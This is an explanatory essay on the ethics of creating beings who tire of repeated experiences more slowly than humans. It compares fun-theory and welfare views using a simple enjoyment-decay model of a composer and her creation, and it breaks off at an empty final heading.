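# Whether it is permissible to create beings who tire of experience more slowly than humans

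## What it means to tire of experience more slowly

A being tires of experience more slowly than a human if it can repeat an experience more often before getting bored. The ethical question is whether creating such a being is good, permissible or wrong. The question took this form in an online discussion of fun theory, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's inquiry into what would make a very long or greatly improved life worth living. It belongs partly to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about which lives people should bring about and how many, and partly to the much older debate over what makes a life go well.

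Suppose a composer can make a new mind. She can listen to a certain piano sonata sixteen times before it bores her. The being she makes is like her in every other way, but it can listen thirty-two times. It is a slower-tiring being, meaning that it can repeat an experience more often than a typical human before the experience becomes boring. Nobody has deceived it, and it does not wish to be different. Whether the composer has done anything wrong depends on exactly what she changed, and "boring" can mean several things.

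### What "boring" can mean

From here on, "boredom" means the unpleasant feeling of wanting to be engaged but not being engaged by what one is doing. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) gives a similar account, treating boredom as a signal that a person's mental engagement does not match the engagement they want.

People also call a thing boring when they enjoy it less than they used to, such as a song they once loved and now skip. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, calls this satiation and defines it as "the drop in enjoyment with repeated consumption". Satiation and the feeling of boredom often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Someone who has eaten enough chocolate cake can stop eating and talk to the other guests without being bored. A student can be bored by the first lecture of a course that is too hard to follow. Danckert and Elpidorou point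 out that novel and demanding situations bore people who can find no meaning in them, while a familiar task does not bore someone whose attention it absorbs.

Finally, "boring" can describe the activity. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) suggests that an activity becomes boring once it stops teaching the one who does it anything new. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who devote their whole civilization to playing the best level of the best video game they ever found. They feel no boredom, and their enjoyment may never fall, but what they do is boring by the human standard. Whether an activity is boring in this sense depends on what the mind doing it has already learned, not on how that mind feels. Whether this kind of boringness is a real fault in a life is disputed.

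### Three settings and a simple model

A designer who wants a being to last longer with the sonata can change at least three things.

The boredom threshold is the level of enjoyment or engagement below which a being starts to feel bored. In *Boredom as Cognitive Allostasis*, Elpidorou compares regulating engagement to regulating temperature. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a desired range, and turns on a heater or cooler to correct it. In this analogy, the boredom threshold is the lower edge of the desired range. If a designer lowers it, the being enjoys an experience as much as before, but its enjoyment can fall further before it wants to stop.

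The rate of tiring is how fast a being's enjoyment of an activity falls with repetition. The standard of sameness is how alike two experiences must be for a being to count the second as a repetition of the first. Yudkowsky also illustrates this with aliens who escape boredom because the pixels of their game are a slightly different shade each time, though a human observer would see them doing the same thing over and over.

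Suppose the first performance of the sonata gives 10 units of enjoyment, and each repetition multiplies the enjoyment by a number *r* between 0 and 1. The *n*th performance then gives 10 × *r*^(*n*−1). Boredom begins when enjoyment falls below 2, so the listener enjoys the sonata without boredom as long as *r*^(*n*−1) ≥ 0.2, or equivalently *n* − 1 ≤ ln 0.2 / ln *r*. For the composer, *r* is 0.9, which makes the right-hand side 15.3, so the sonata lasts for 16 performances. If the being's *r* is 0.95, the right-hand side is 31.4 and the sonata lasts for 32. Reducing the loss of enjoyment at each repetition from 10 per cent to 5 per cent therefore doubles the number of performances before boredom begins.

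The composer could have reached 32 performances in other ways. She could have kept *r* at 0.9 and lowered the boredom threshold from 2 to 0.36. Or she could have kept *r* at 0.9 and the threshold at 2, but made the being stricter about what counts as the same piece, so that it hears the sonata played by two pianists as two different pieces. If the pianists take turns, the being gets 16 performances from each.

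| Listener | Performances before boredom | Enjoyment of the 16th | Enjoyment of the 32nd |
|---|---|---|---|
| The composer | 16 | 2.06 | bored since the 17th |
| Slower rate of tiring (*r* = 0.95) | 32 | 4.63 | 2.04 |
| Lower boredom threshold (0.36) | 32 | 2.06 | 0.38 |
| Finer standard of sameness (two pianists in turn) | 32 | 4.78 | 2.06 |

All three beings tire more slowly in the sense that matters to the question, but their lives differ, so we learn rather little about how a being's life goes from hearing that it "bores half as easily as a human." The being with the lowered threshold enjoys the sonata no more than the composer does. It sits through 16 more performances that she would find dull, and by the end it gets almost nothing from them. The being with the finer standard of sameness is nearly indistinguishable from the one with the slower rate of tiring as long as the pianists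 alternate. With only one pianist, the first is bored after 16 performances, as the composer is.

(Starting enjoyment matters as well, though less than one might expect. A listener who begins at 20 instead of 10, with *r* at 0.9 and the threshold at 2, lasts for only 22 performances. The examples here keep it at 10.)

### How well the model fits human enjoyment

Redden takes it as established that nearly everyone tires of nearly every experience, given enough repetition. *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* (Galak and Redden, 2018) sorts the causes into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflection on their own consumption.

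There is also some support for a decline by a constant proportion. Psychologists call the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus habituation, and they have kept an agreed list of its regularities for decades. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) quotes a version of the list in which the decline is exponential in many cases, as the model assumes, and linear in others. This support is indirect, however, because the list describes how often or how strongly organisms of many species respond, not how much they enjoy anything.

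Humans also tire at different rates. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (2022) distinguishes people whose enjoyment stays flat from those whose enjoyment declines steadily and those whose enjoyment drops early. A person's profile for one stimulus helps to predict their profile for another, and for the same stimulus at a later date. Some people therefore tire more slowly than others, and people do not generally think that their parents wronged them by creating them. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) presents evidence that stimulant drugs also slow the process by which a repeated reward loses its effect on behaviour. The evidence concerns how much an animal will do for a reward, which may not match how much the animal enjoys it.

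How quickly people tire of an experience can depend on what they count as the same. In *Reducing Satiation*, Redden (2008) had people eat jelly beans and found that their enjoyment fell more slowly when he sorted the sweets by flavour (cherry, orange) than when he called them all jelly beans. Attention to the differences made the eating seem less repetitive. Finer distinctions do not always help, however. *When promoting similarity slows satiation* (2018) reports five studies, with music, art and food, in which looking for similarities could slow satiation, apparently because people who grouped the items together noticed how much variety the group contained.

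The model leaves out, among other things, that enjoyment often rises before it falls. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) examined the records of 125,000 users of a music streaming service, each of whom had been exposed to at least one of 124 newly released tracks forty times within two months. The probability that a user would listen for at least thirty seconds rose until about the twelfth exposure on the fitted curve, then slowly declined. For classic rock albums, which most listeners presumably knew already, it only declined. Thirty seconds of listening is a rough measure of interest and a rougher one of enjoyment, and anyone exposed to a track forty times in two months is probably a fan. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of more than 268 curves in which the rise and fall appeared for stimuli in general but reversed for sounds. So the model fits a familiar sonata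 better than a new one, and even there the exact curve is uncertain.

Recovery is a more serious omission. Redden reports that people who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation, whereas people who had heard the chorus of a favourite song twenty times seemed hardly to have recovered three weeks later. The counts of 16 and 32 therefore apply to performances in close succession. The composer might enjoy the sonata hundreds of times over her lifetime if she spaced the performances well. But habituation tends to become faster after several rounds of repetition and rest, so a realistic *r* would not stay constant.

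Habituation also tends to level off, and the level need not be zero. If enjoyment of the sonata sank towards 3 instead, it would never reach the threshold of 2, and the listener would never be bored, however small *r* was. By raising this level, a designer can make a being that does not tire at all instead of one that tires slowly.

How quickly a being tires of an experience also depends partly on what it remembers and believes about its own past. Redden describes evidence that people satiate less when distraction or amnesia leaves them remembering less of what they have consumed. In one experiment, people enjoyed a beach photograph less after a rigged rating scale led them to think they had seen it comparatively often. The composer could have made her creation enjoy the sonata for twice as long by giving it a poor memory, but most people would judge that quite differently from giving it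 a greater capacity for sustained enjoyment.

### The moral terms

Well-being is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Some hold that only pleasure and the absence of suffering count, others that well-being means getting what one wants, and others that knowledge or friendship can benefit a person beyond any enjoyment they bring. If only pleasure counts, another sixteen enjoyable performances are a gain for the composer's being, provided they do not displace something better, but they may add less if learning counts for its own sake.

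A life worth living is one that contains more good than bad for the one who lives it. Such a life can still be duller, shorter or poorer than most.

On the total view, one population is better than another if it contains a greater sum of well-being. Suppose the composer can make a being with a lifetime well-being of 60, a different being with a lifetime well-being of 80, or no being, and her choice affects nobody else. The best option is to make the being with 80. Making the being with 60 is less good, but still better than making nobody, because it adds 60 to the sum. Making a being would be worse than making nobody only if its life contained more bad than good, for example if its lifetime well-being were −10.

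Saying that a creation is less good than an alternative is thus a weaker charge than saying that it makes the world worse. Saying that it is forbidden is a different kind of charge, because it concerns what the maker may do, not how the outcomes rank. Most people think that they may spend an evening at home even when they could do more good elsewhere, and that they may not break a serious promise just because breaking it would do slightly more good. A ranking implies a prohibition only when combined with a further principle, such as that people must always bring about the best outcome open to them. That principle is very demanding, and it would forbid the composer to make the being with 60 whenever she could make the one with 80. The commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who raised the question wrote only that creating a being too far from the human median would be "bad", which could mean any of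 the three.

It also matters that the composer creates a new being rather than altering an existing one. Suppose she gave her neighbour a drug that slowed the neighbour's rate of tiring. The neighbour could have consented or refused, and one could ask whether the drug left her better off. She already had tastes and plans, and perhaps loved hunting for unfamiliar music, which she now has less reason to do. Yudkowsky considers a similar case when he allows that a mind able to edit itself might reasonably stop certain kinds of introspection from boring it, though there the person who makes the change also lives with it. The composer's new being has no earlier condition to compare with its present one, and it could not have consented or refused because it did not exist before she made it. Anyone who thinks the composer acted wrongly therefore needs a reason other than what the being lost or would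 have refused, though either could support an objection to drugging the neighbour.

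## The fun-theory view: a being should need new things about as much as humans do

Yudkowsky holds that discovering new things is part of what makes a life worth having, even for someone who would not miss it. On that view, the composer may have given her creation a poorer life by making it content with the same sonata for twice as long, even though it has lost nothing and has no complaint.

### Peer and the table legs

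Yudkowsky worked out the view partly in reply to Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Permutation City*. One character, Peer, is a human mind running as software. A second program, his "exoself", gives him a new vocation at random intervals, and he finds each one completely absorbing while it lasts. At one point he has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he proved new results in group theory, a branch of algebra. Earlier still he wrote over three hundred comic operas and spent sixty-seven years studying the brain.

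In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky calls this passage "utterly horrifying". He might carve one table leg himself, if he could learn something non-obvious from it. But a mind that rewires itself to love carving could just as easily rewire itself to love tic-tac-toe, or to lie on a pillow in permanent orgasm, and he thinks none of these is a worthy use of a human-level intelligence. He also objects that Peer learns nothing from the last leg that he had not already learned from the others, and thinks a mind that changes so little is hardly experiencing time.

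Several readers defended Peer. One knew a professor of mathematics who had made a great many bows as a hobby and still enjoyed it. Another argued that a carver can pursue perfection without ever reaching it. Yudkowsky can accept both cases if the bowmaker and the perfectionist keep learning. It is harder for him to answer the reader who thought Peer's satisfaction settled the matter and asked what was really wrong with carving legs. Here he relies mostly on the example itself, which will persuade only people who share his reaction to it.

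Another reader noticed that Peer took up carving after mathematics because the exoself happened to pick it, not because he had run out of better things to do. Peer's life as a whole is therefore more varied than almost any human's, even though boredom never moves him from one pursuit to the next.

Yudkowsky read the passage differently, as a picture of someone who has used up everything more interesting than table legs. He takes that worry seriously because learning uses up fun. A person who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time may discover several general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest in place. The second scrambled cube may still be difficult, but the person can't discover those ideas again. They will probably learn less from a larger or four-dimensional cube than they did from the first.

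Yudkowsky denies that clever minds run out of fun sooner, though this seems to imply that they do. He considers whether Peer should make himself too stupid to generalize from one table leg to the next, since chimpanzees can spend their lives on tasks that would bore a human. He rejects the suggestion because a chimpanzee cannot understand the Rubik's Cube at all. The problems that are fun for a mind lie between the trivial and the impossible. As the mind improves, some problems become trivial while others come within reach, and he thinks that more come within reach than drop out. Even if the number of enjoyable problems grew only as *N*², where *N* stands roughly for the size of the mind, a mind twice the size would have four times as many. The number of problems it could represent at all would grow much faster, as 2^*N*.

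Yudkowsky admits that he has not proved this. He comes closest with the Busy Beaver problem, the problem of finding the longest time a simple computing machine with *N* internal states can run before it halts. No single method solves it for every *N*, so larger machines might keep requiring new insights forever. He grants that a reader might not want to spend eternity working on it.

If he is right that interesting problems won't run out, a very long life gives a designer no reason to make a being that tires slowly, because the designer could make one that keeps learning instead. If they do run out, slower tiring looks more like a sensible adaptation.

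### Which repetitions ought to bore a mind

*In Praise of Boredom* exempts two kinds of activity from Yudkowsky's demand for novelty. One kind, like breathing, is unavoidably repetitive and supports a mind's other activities. The other is so general that it leaves room for endless variety, like thinking, or changing one's beliefs in response to evidence. A physicist who got bored with using evidence and decided to believe whatever she read on an internet message board would not make her life more interesting. Yudkowsky thinks a mind should seek change between these extremes, in what he calls mid-level novelty, meaning new experiences that teach something. Some readers thought he needed only one exemption, for whatever serves as a means to something else. For example, people who play *Super Mario Brothers* do not tire of jumping, because jumping gets them across the level.

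He regards mid-level novelty as an end in itself. Evolution may have made humans restless because restless ancestors found more food, but humans now explore for the sake of exploring, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control. Whether any rational agent would have to get bored is a separate dispute. He describes how boredom ought to work in the long run, but he expects that the human emotion responds to cruder cues, such as predictability and apparent effort.

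That concession means human boredom can come at the wrong time. Suppose the composer could hear something new in the sonata up to the 25th performance. She gets bored after 16, so she misses nine performances that would have taught her something. Her creation stays for all 32, learns from the first 25 and gets nothing new from the last seven. If learning is what counts, the composer's sort of boredom is not obviously better.

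Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) argues that humans get bored with problems that would occupy apes for years, and more intelligent minds would get bored with problems that occupy humans, but each kind of mind has its own harder problems. How quickly an activity should become boring therefore depends on how quickly the mind learns from it. A being that needed 32 performances to learn what the composer learns in 16 could tire half as fast as she does and still meet Yudkowsky's standard. In that essay, he rules out a mind that finds everything new only because someone has switched off its ability to notice repetition.

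He applies the standard to aliens who get bored more easily than humans, as well as to the civilization that plays one level of one game forever. The easily bored aliens might look at one day in one human life and not bother with the rest. Humans would find them needlessly chaotic, because they would never play a game for long enough to get good at it. If two species had similar enough boredom, each might find the other's civilization worth visiting, since each new piece of art would be recognizably good and unlike the ones before.

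### A mind with everything except boredom

Yudkowsky makes his strongest claim about boredom in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine a mind that has almost every human value but lacks the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one extremely good experience and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach. He argues that this future would be nearly worthless even though the mind shares most human values, and concludes that losing just one component of human value can destroy almost all of it.

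He says in the same essay that he would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, so his view does not come from hostility to strange minds. He argues that a future worth welcoming does not come about by accident, and that the human dislike of repetition would help bring it about.

But that mind never gets bored, whereas the composer's creation gets bored somewhat more slowly than she does. Suppose a listener always chooses the piece she would enjoy most at that moment. The sonata starts at 10 units of enjoyment, and an unfamiliar quartet would give her 5. The composer's *r* is 0.9, so the sonata falls below 5 after 7 performances and she moves on to the quartet. With an *r* of 0.95 she would move on after 14, with 0.99 after 69, and with 0.999 after 693. She would stay with the sonata forever only if *r* were exactly 1, or if her enjoyment levelled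 off above 5. A being that tires very slowly could come close to Yudkowsky's nightmare within an ordinary lifetime, but one that tires half as fast as a human would not.

Yudkowsky later gave a version in which the aliens do get bored, but much less than we do. He says only that they might still devote most of their computing power to replaying a single peak experience, with trivial variations. This is closer to the composer's case, but it concerns a whole civilization, whereas one unusually patient listener living among ordinary humans does not decide what happens to everything else.

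A later forum essay, *Against Against Boredom*, sketches a toy moral theory in which an agent estimates how many future states it could reach and acts to keep that number as large as possible. The theory is meant to explain what would be objectionable about eliminating boredom, so it too leaves open whether reducing boredom would be objectionable.

### A range around the human median

A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* suggested that fun theory should have "error bars" around the acceptable level of boredom. In the commenter's view, a creature that gets bored *x*% less easily than the median human might still be worthwhile, but creating one that gets bored *x*+1% less easily would be bad unless it was useful for something. Another reader had contrasted people who can happily play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who must have each new *Final Fantasy*, a series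 of long adventure games. The commenter wondered whether the *Mario Kart* players had a finer eye for detail and so noticed something new in every race, which was partly why the commenter could watch *King Kong* repeatedly.

The commenter's remark about "error bars" reads more naturally as a claim about tolerance, that some departure from the human level of boredom is acceptable but more is not. Since error bars usually show how uncertain a measurement is, the commenter might instead have meant that nobody knows exactly how much boredom is best, so beings near the human level deserve the benefit of the doubt. The tolerance reading, combined with what Yudkowsky argues, gives the following argument.

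1. Mid-level novelty is good for its own sake, and a life with much less of it than a human life is worse for that reason.
2. The less easily repetition bores a being, the less mid-level novelty its life will contain.
3. There is some percentage *x* such that a being up to *x*% less easily bored than the median human has enough novelty in its life to be worth creating, while a being beyond that point does not.
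4. Creating a being whose life contains too little novelty is bad unless the being is useful enough to make up for it.
5. So creating a being more than *x*% less easily bored than the median human is bad, unless the being is useful enough.

Peer's case counts against the claim that a being who gets bored less will seek less novelty. His exoself moves him from brain science to opera to algebra without his having to get bored first. A designer could likewise give a slower-tiring being strong curiosity, a varied job or friends who take it to concerts. Boredom is one way to make a mind look for new things, and a being with less of it might look for them anyway. The argument is therefore strongest against creating a being whose maker has weakened its boredom and put nothing in its place.

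The word "bad" is also hard to justify. Yudkowsky's examples give some support to the claim that a being with little novelty in its life is worse than one with more, but less support to the claim that it is worse than no being at all. He describes a future without boredom as pointless and dull, something whose loss nobody would mourn. That sounds like a value near zero, not the negative value that a future full of torture would have. If the composer's creation had a life worth almost nothing, making it would be roughly neutral on the total view, and bad mainly because she could have made something better with the same effort.

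The exception for useful beings fits best with the idea that benefits can outweigh the badness, since people do not usually think that usefulness excuses a serious wrong. But the exception could be very large. Beings that do not mind repetition are useful for repetitive work, and that is probably the main reason anyone would want to make them. The further a being lies beyond *x*, the more likely it is to qualify for the exception.

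The commenter mentioned only beings that get bored less easily than humans, but Yudkowsky's restless aliens suggest that a being could also get bored too easily. This is true if the reason for wanting novelty is that it teaches something. Someone who quits every instrument after one lesson hears many new sounds but never learns to play, and so misses the deeper discoveries that only practice makes possible.

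### Whose boredom?

It is not clear why the range should be centred on humans. Yudkowsky answers that people can judge a future only by values they have, and his are human. That may explain why he cares about novelty, but it does not explain why the human median matters. If a drug made most people half as easily bored, the median would move, and a being once outside the range might fall within it. Yudkowsky presumably would not think the drug had made the being's life better.

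He also does not think every human habit is worth copying. In *Singularity Fun Theory* he suggests that people keep enjoying food partly because evolution weakened their sense of repetition about eating, which they had to do every day. He counts this against the present human condition. Elsewhere in the essay, discussing changes to other emotions, he writes that "there's no point in being too faithful to the human mode of existence."

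In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether Yudkowsky's concept of boredom was a human standard or only his own. Hanson observed that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as the money, status and sex keep coming. When they want a new car every year or a promotion every two, they want it as a sign of status and do not expect to learn anything from it.

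One reply was that Hanson overlooked the everyday variety in these lives, since such people do not eat the same food every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. Another reader thought these people would find life unbearable if it became nearly as repetitive as one level of a video game. People might also value novelty when they think about their lives as a whole but neglect it from day to day. Others replied that people often learn without calling it learning, like a football player who practises field goals.

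These replies make it plausible that nearly everyone needs some variety, but Yudkowsky claims that people need more than that. A man who eats fish on Monday and chicken on Tuesday gets variety but learns almost nothing from it. He may notice small differences in the chicken, as the commenter noticed new details in *King Kong*, but if that counts as learning, the composer's creation may also be learning when it hears the sonata for the 30th time. Another reader made roughly this complaint about the *King Kong* example, and suggested that people might need a new word if "novelty" was going to cover rewatching a film.

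If Hanson is right, a range centred on the human median would include many beings whose lives Yudkowsky would find dull. It would also have to be wide enough to include people whose enjoyment hardly falls with repetition, unless their parents did something bad by having them. A range that wide might well include the composer's creation too.

### An attempt to formalize fun

In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) tried to describe more exactly how fun differs between minds. They define a function, fun(*x*, *y*), which is true when a mind *x* can turn a piece of information *y* into knowledge and at least one further condition holds. Either the mind has never done this with *y* before, which they call novelty fun, or it enjoys working on *y* whether or not *y* is new, which they call process fun.

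A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Someone who hears a familiar song in a new mood has process fun. Euler may also have had process fun when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, about two thousand years after Euclid had proved it. Cleaning the dishes is neither kind of fun for most people. Ziesche and Yampolskiy could not prove that the function is true in infinitely many cases, either for minds in general or for human minds.

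For the composer, only the first performance of the sonata counts as novelty fun, and whatever she enjoys after that must be process fun. The function does not include how many times a listener has heard the piece, so it cannot distinguish the composer from her creation. One could add a number *n* for the performance, so that fun(*x*, *y*, *n*) is true for the composer up to *n* = 16 and for her creation up to *n* = 32. Another problem is that the definition counts anything new as fun if the mind can understand it, although Ziesche and Yampolskiy point out that people find many new things boring.

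Even with these repairs, the function would describe only what a mind enjoys. Ziesche and Yampolskiy allow for a mind that has fun no matter what it does, and they discuss the philosopher David Pearce's prediction that technology will make boredom "neurochemically impossible", so that even uninterrupted dishwashing would be continuous fun. Anyone who thought a mind was better off the more things it found fun would have to rank such a mind above every human, whereas Yudkowsky would see it as another Peer. This disagreement is about what enjoyment is worth, so a more precise account of who enjoys what does not settle it.

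### How much boredom people would keep

People do not always value their own boredom. In September 2009, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on the same forum as Yudkowsky, gave two examples: a music lover who regrets that his favourite piece no longer moves him as it first did, and a wife who wishes she were still as deeply in love with her husband. Both might well choose to tire more slowly if they could. Dai guessed that people who thought about it carefully would reduce some of their boredoms without removing them completely.

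He presented this as a bet, with little argument, and it concerns what people would do to themselves, not what beings they would create. But if he is right, humans would not choose their present level on reflection, and a range centred on what they would choose might be shifted towards slower tiring. The composer's creation could then be closer to the middle of that range than the composer herself.

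Dai also warned that someone who edits away only some boredoms may end up endlessly repeating the one thing that no longer bores them. Suppose the composer has a hundred activities, each of which loses 10 per cent of its enjoyment with every repetition, and the sonata is her favourite. If she removes the loss from the sonata alone, her average loss falls by only one per cent, from 10 per cent to 9.9, but if she always does what she enjoys most at the moment, she will only ever listen to the sonata. If she halves the loss for all hundred activities, her average loss falls by 50 per cent, and she still moves from one activity to another. A limit stated as a single percentage could therefore allow the first change and forbid the second, although the first is much closer to what Yudkowsky fears.

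## The welfare view: slower tiring leaves more to enjoy

On the welfare view, how good a life is depends on how it feels to live it. This gives little reason to prefer the composer's rate of tiring to her creation's, because the new being is bored less and its enjoyment lasts longer. If the two lives are otherwise alike, the being's life is at least as good as a human's, and making such a being is at least as good as making another human.

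The welfare view fits most easily with hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and displeasure make a life go well or badly. In its account of hedonism, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists boredom among the displeasures, alongside agony and despair. But people who reject hedonism can also think that boredom is bad for the person who feels it.

### Schopenhauer and Pearce on boredom

The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer took boredom as evidence that life has no value in itself. He argued that people struggle to meet their needs, and once they have met them, they must work to keep boredom away. If life had value in itself, he thought, merely existing would satisfy us and we would never be bored.

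This remark does not show that we should make beings that do not get bored. Even if a life with value in itself would never bore its owner, a life might be free of boredom and still have no value. Schopenhauer's premise is also doubtful. A man who gets bored sitting in an empty room has learned that bare existence is not enough for him, but music and friends may still be worth having. Bare existence does not satisfy the composer's creation either, since it needs the sonata.

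Schopenhauer's description of human life is more useful to the welfare view than his argument. If people swing between want and boredom, a being less prone to boredom would suffer less, and that would be a reason to create it instead of a human. Schopenhauer himself thought human life must be some kind of mistake, so he probably would not have recommended creating either.

David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, treats boredom as a fault that engineers could repair. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) argues that discontent is often bad for people but good for their genes, so evolution has given the brain mechanisms that pull a good mood back down. Psychologists call the result the hedonic treadmill. Pearce thinks it would leave most people periodically bored, depressed or anxious even in a recreated Garden of Eden. He predicts that even if software one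 day gave everyone any virtual world they wanted at very little cost, boredom would return unless someone altered the brain's reward system.

If he is right, the composer cannot escape boredom for long just by buying more records. His evidence that a brain could work differently is suggestive but thin. Rats with electrodes in their reward circuits will stimulate themselves for days, neglecting food and sleep, and apparently never get bored or build up a tolerance. But their persistence, like that of animals given stimulants, may not reflect enjoyment. In the early 1950s, tuberculosis patients in an American sanatorium became exceptionally happy after a few weeks on a drug called iproniazid, and according to Pearce the effect did not wear off as it does with recreational drugs. Their mood improved generally, which does not mean that they could listen to the same song for longer.

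The psychologist Brock Bastian objects, in *The Other Side of Happiness*, that habituation makes both pleasure and pain less intense over time. This is a good reason to doubt that massages or new cars will give existing humans endless pleasure. It is a weaker objection to Pearce, who proposes to change how habituation works. It does not apply to the composer's creation, because she has already made that change in it.

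Pearce would allow people to choose the life of the self-stimulating rat, but he does not recommend it. He claims that higher activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, tends to widen the range of things an animal finds worth doing. If so, a designer might be able to weaken boredom while strengthening curiosity, which would answer much of Yudkowsky's complaint about the table legs. In a discussion on his website, HedWeb (2026), Pearce also distances himself from uniform bliss, because feelings that never varied could no longer signal anything. He prefers to raise the whole range of feeling and keep the dips. A being designed this way would be closer to one that tires slowly than to one that never tires.

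His case supports reducing boredom better than it supports creating beings so that they can enjoy life. A profile on HedWeb describes him as a negative utilitarian, someone who prioritizes ending suffering, and quotes his view that maximizing happiness is not comparably urgent. If only suffering counted, creating a being that spent one hour of its life bored would be better than creating a human who spent thousands of hours bored, but creating no one would be better still.

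Most people would not accept Pearce's remedy for themselves. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports a BBC poll in which 72 per cent of respondents said they would refuse a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. Yet 81 per cent wanted the government to aim at the greatest happiness instead of the greatest wealth. Perhaps those who would refuse the drug want to be happy about something, or worry that it would turn them into someone else. That worry does not apply to the composer's creation, because making it does not change an existing person.

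### How much more enjoyment?

The simple model of the sonata gives some idea of how much a being gains by tiring slowly. Over *n* performances, a listener gets 10 × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*) units of enjoyment. The composer, whose *r* is 0.9, gets about 81 units from 16 performances before she is bored, while her creation, whose *r* is 0.95, gets about 161 units from 32.

The being therefore gets twice as much enjoyment from the sonata, but it also spends twice as long listening. It and the composer both average about 5 units per performance, because both start at 10 and stop at around 2, though the being takes longer to get there. If each moves on to an equally good piece at that point, then over 320 performances the composer gets 1,629 units from 20 pieces, and her creation gets 1,613 units from 10. Slower tiring halves the number of pieces the being needs but doesn't raise its enjoyment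 per hour.

Slower tiring makes more difference if the sonata is all there is to enjoy. Over 32 performances, the composer gets about 97 units and her creation gets 161. The last 16 performances give the composer only 15 units, not counting the unpleasantness of boredom. If boredom takes away more than about one unit per performance, she would be better off sitting in silence during those 16.

Most people change the record before they are sick of it. Suppose the two listeners rotate through a shared library of equally good pieces, so that each piece gets an equal share of the 320 performances.

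| Pieces in the library | Composer's enjoyment | Her creation's enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 20 | 1,629 | 2,239 |
| 10 | 966 | 1,613 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 |

With 320 pieces, neither listener hears anything twice, so it does not matter how fast they tire. With 20, the being gets 37 per cent more enjoyment than the composer, and with a single piece it gets twice as much. Slower tiring thus increases enjoyment only when there are too few new things to avoid repetition.

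A person with a normal lifespan and a music library may not run short of things to enjoy, because enjoyment of familiar pieces recovers with rest. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* gave the example of eating strawberries every six months, which may never be as good as the first ones but do not obviously keep getting worse. Another suggested valuing the whole sequence of strawberries on Tuesday, blueberries on Wednesday and bananas on Thursday, rather than valuing each strawberry separately. If each piece of music recovers while the others are playing, ten pieces can give as much enjoyment as a much larger collection.

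Excellent things may be scarce even when decent ones are plentiful. Suppose nothing matches the sonata, but the unfamiliar quartets never run out, and each gives 5 units of enjoyment. If both listeners always choose what they would enjoy most, then over 32 performances the composer gets 177 units and her creation gets 192. The quartets keep the gain to about 9 per cent, because a listener who tires of the sonata can turn to them instead.

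New things are more likely to run out in a very long life, and theologians have long had to consider this problem for eternal life in heaven. On some accounts, the blessed avoid boredom because they go on developing forever. Hill (2018), in *In Defence of Inactivity*, argues that a static heaven, in which they do not develop, deals with boredom more successfully. Its residents cannot depend on a supply of new things, so they must be able to do without one. Yudkowsky expects interesting problems to keep coming, so on his view there is less need for beings with this ability.

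A being gets none of this extra enjoyment if its designer has only lowered the level of enjoyment at which it gets bored. It does worse than the composer when other music is available. She gets bored and switches to a fresh piece after 16 performances, so she averages about 5 units of enjoyment per performance, while the being stays for all 32 and averages 3.

HedWeb's *Objections* raises a similar worry about the future Pearce proposes, that contented beings might get stuck in a state that is better than ours but much worse than it could be. Pearce replies, in part, that even this would be far better than our present state. But the being with the lowered threshold could get stuck with less enjoyment than humans already have. If boredom is only mildly unpleasant, the welfare view may count against creating that being.

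### Minds that get more out of less

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss artificial minds that could benefit far more than humans from the same resources. They call such a mind a "super-beneficiary" instead of a "utility monster". The philosopher Robert Nozick used the older term for a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it.

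"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" says little about habituation. Shulman and Bostrom observe that boredom and tolerance gradually reduce the pleasure people take in repeated stimuli and lasting good conditions. They suggest that designers could loosen these limits in digital minds so that intense pleasure could last, but they do not say how far or estimate the gain. The suggestion is part of one of the nine routes to super-beneficiaries they list, which also include running minds faster and copying them cheaply. They add that building such a mind may be cheaper than altering a human, who might need brain surgery and might lose something valuable about herself in the process.

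Whether the composer's creation is a super-beneficiary depends on which resources are scarce. Suppose keeping a listener alive for one performance takes one unit of resources, and each listener needs new pieces written specially. If writing the pieces takes no resources, and each listener moves on when bored, the composer and her creation get about the same enjoyment per unit. If each piece takes 16 units to write, her creation gets 32 per cent more than she does, and if each takes 160, it gets 81 per cent more. However many resources new pieces take, her creation never gets quite twice as much as she does. This advantage is modest compared with some of Shulman and Bostrom's other routes, such as minds that think thousands of times faster than humans.

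Slower tiring may also make a being better off if well-being involves more than pleasure. On the theory that well-being consists in getting what one wants, Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds that are trivially easy to satisfy because they want only something like a certain red button being pressed at least once. A being that keeps wanting a sonata it already has is also easy to satisfy, though to a lesser degree. On theories that value achievement, they imagine minds that pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation. A pianist who can practise a difficult passage 32 times before tiring of it may well learn to play it better than one who gives up after 16.

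### Players who need newer games

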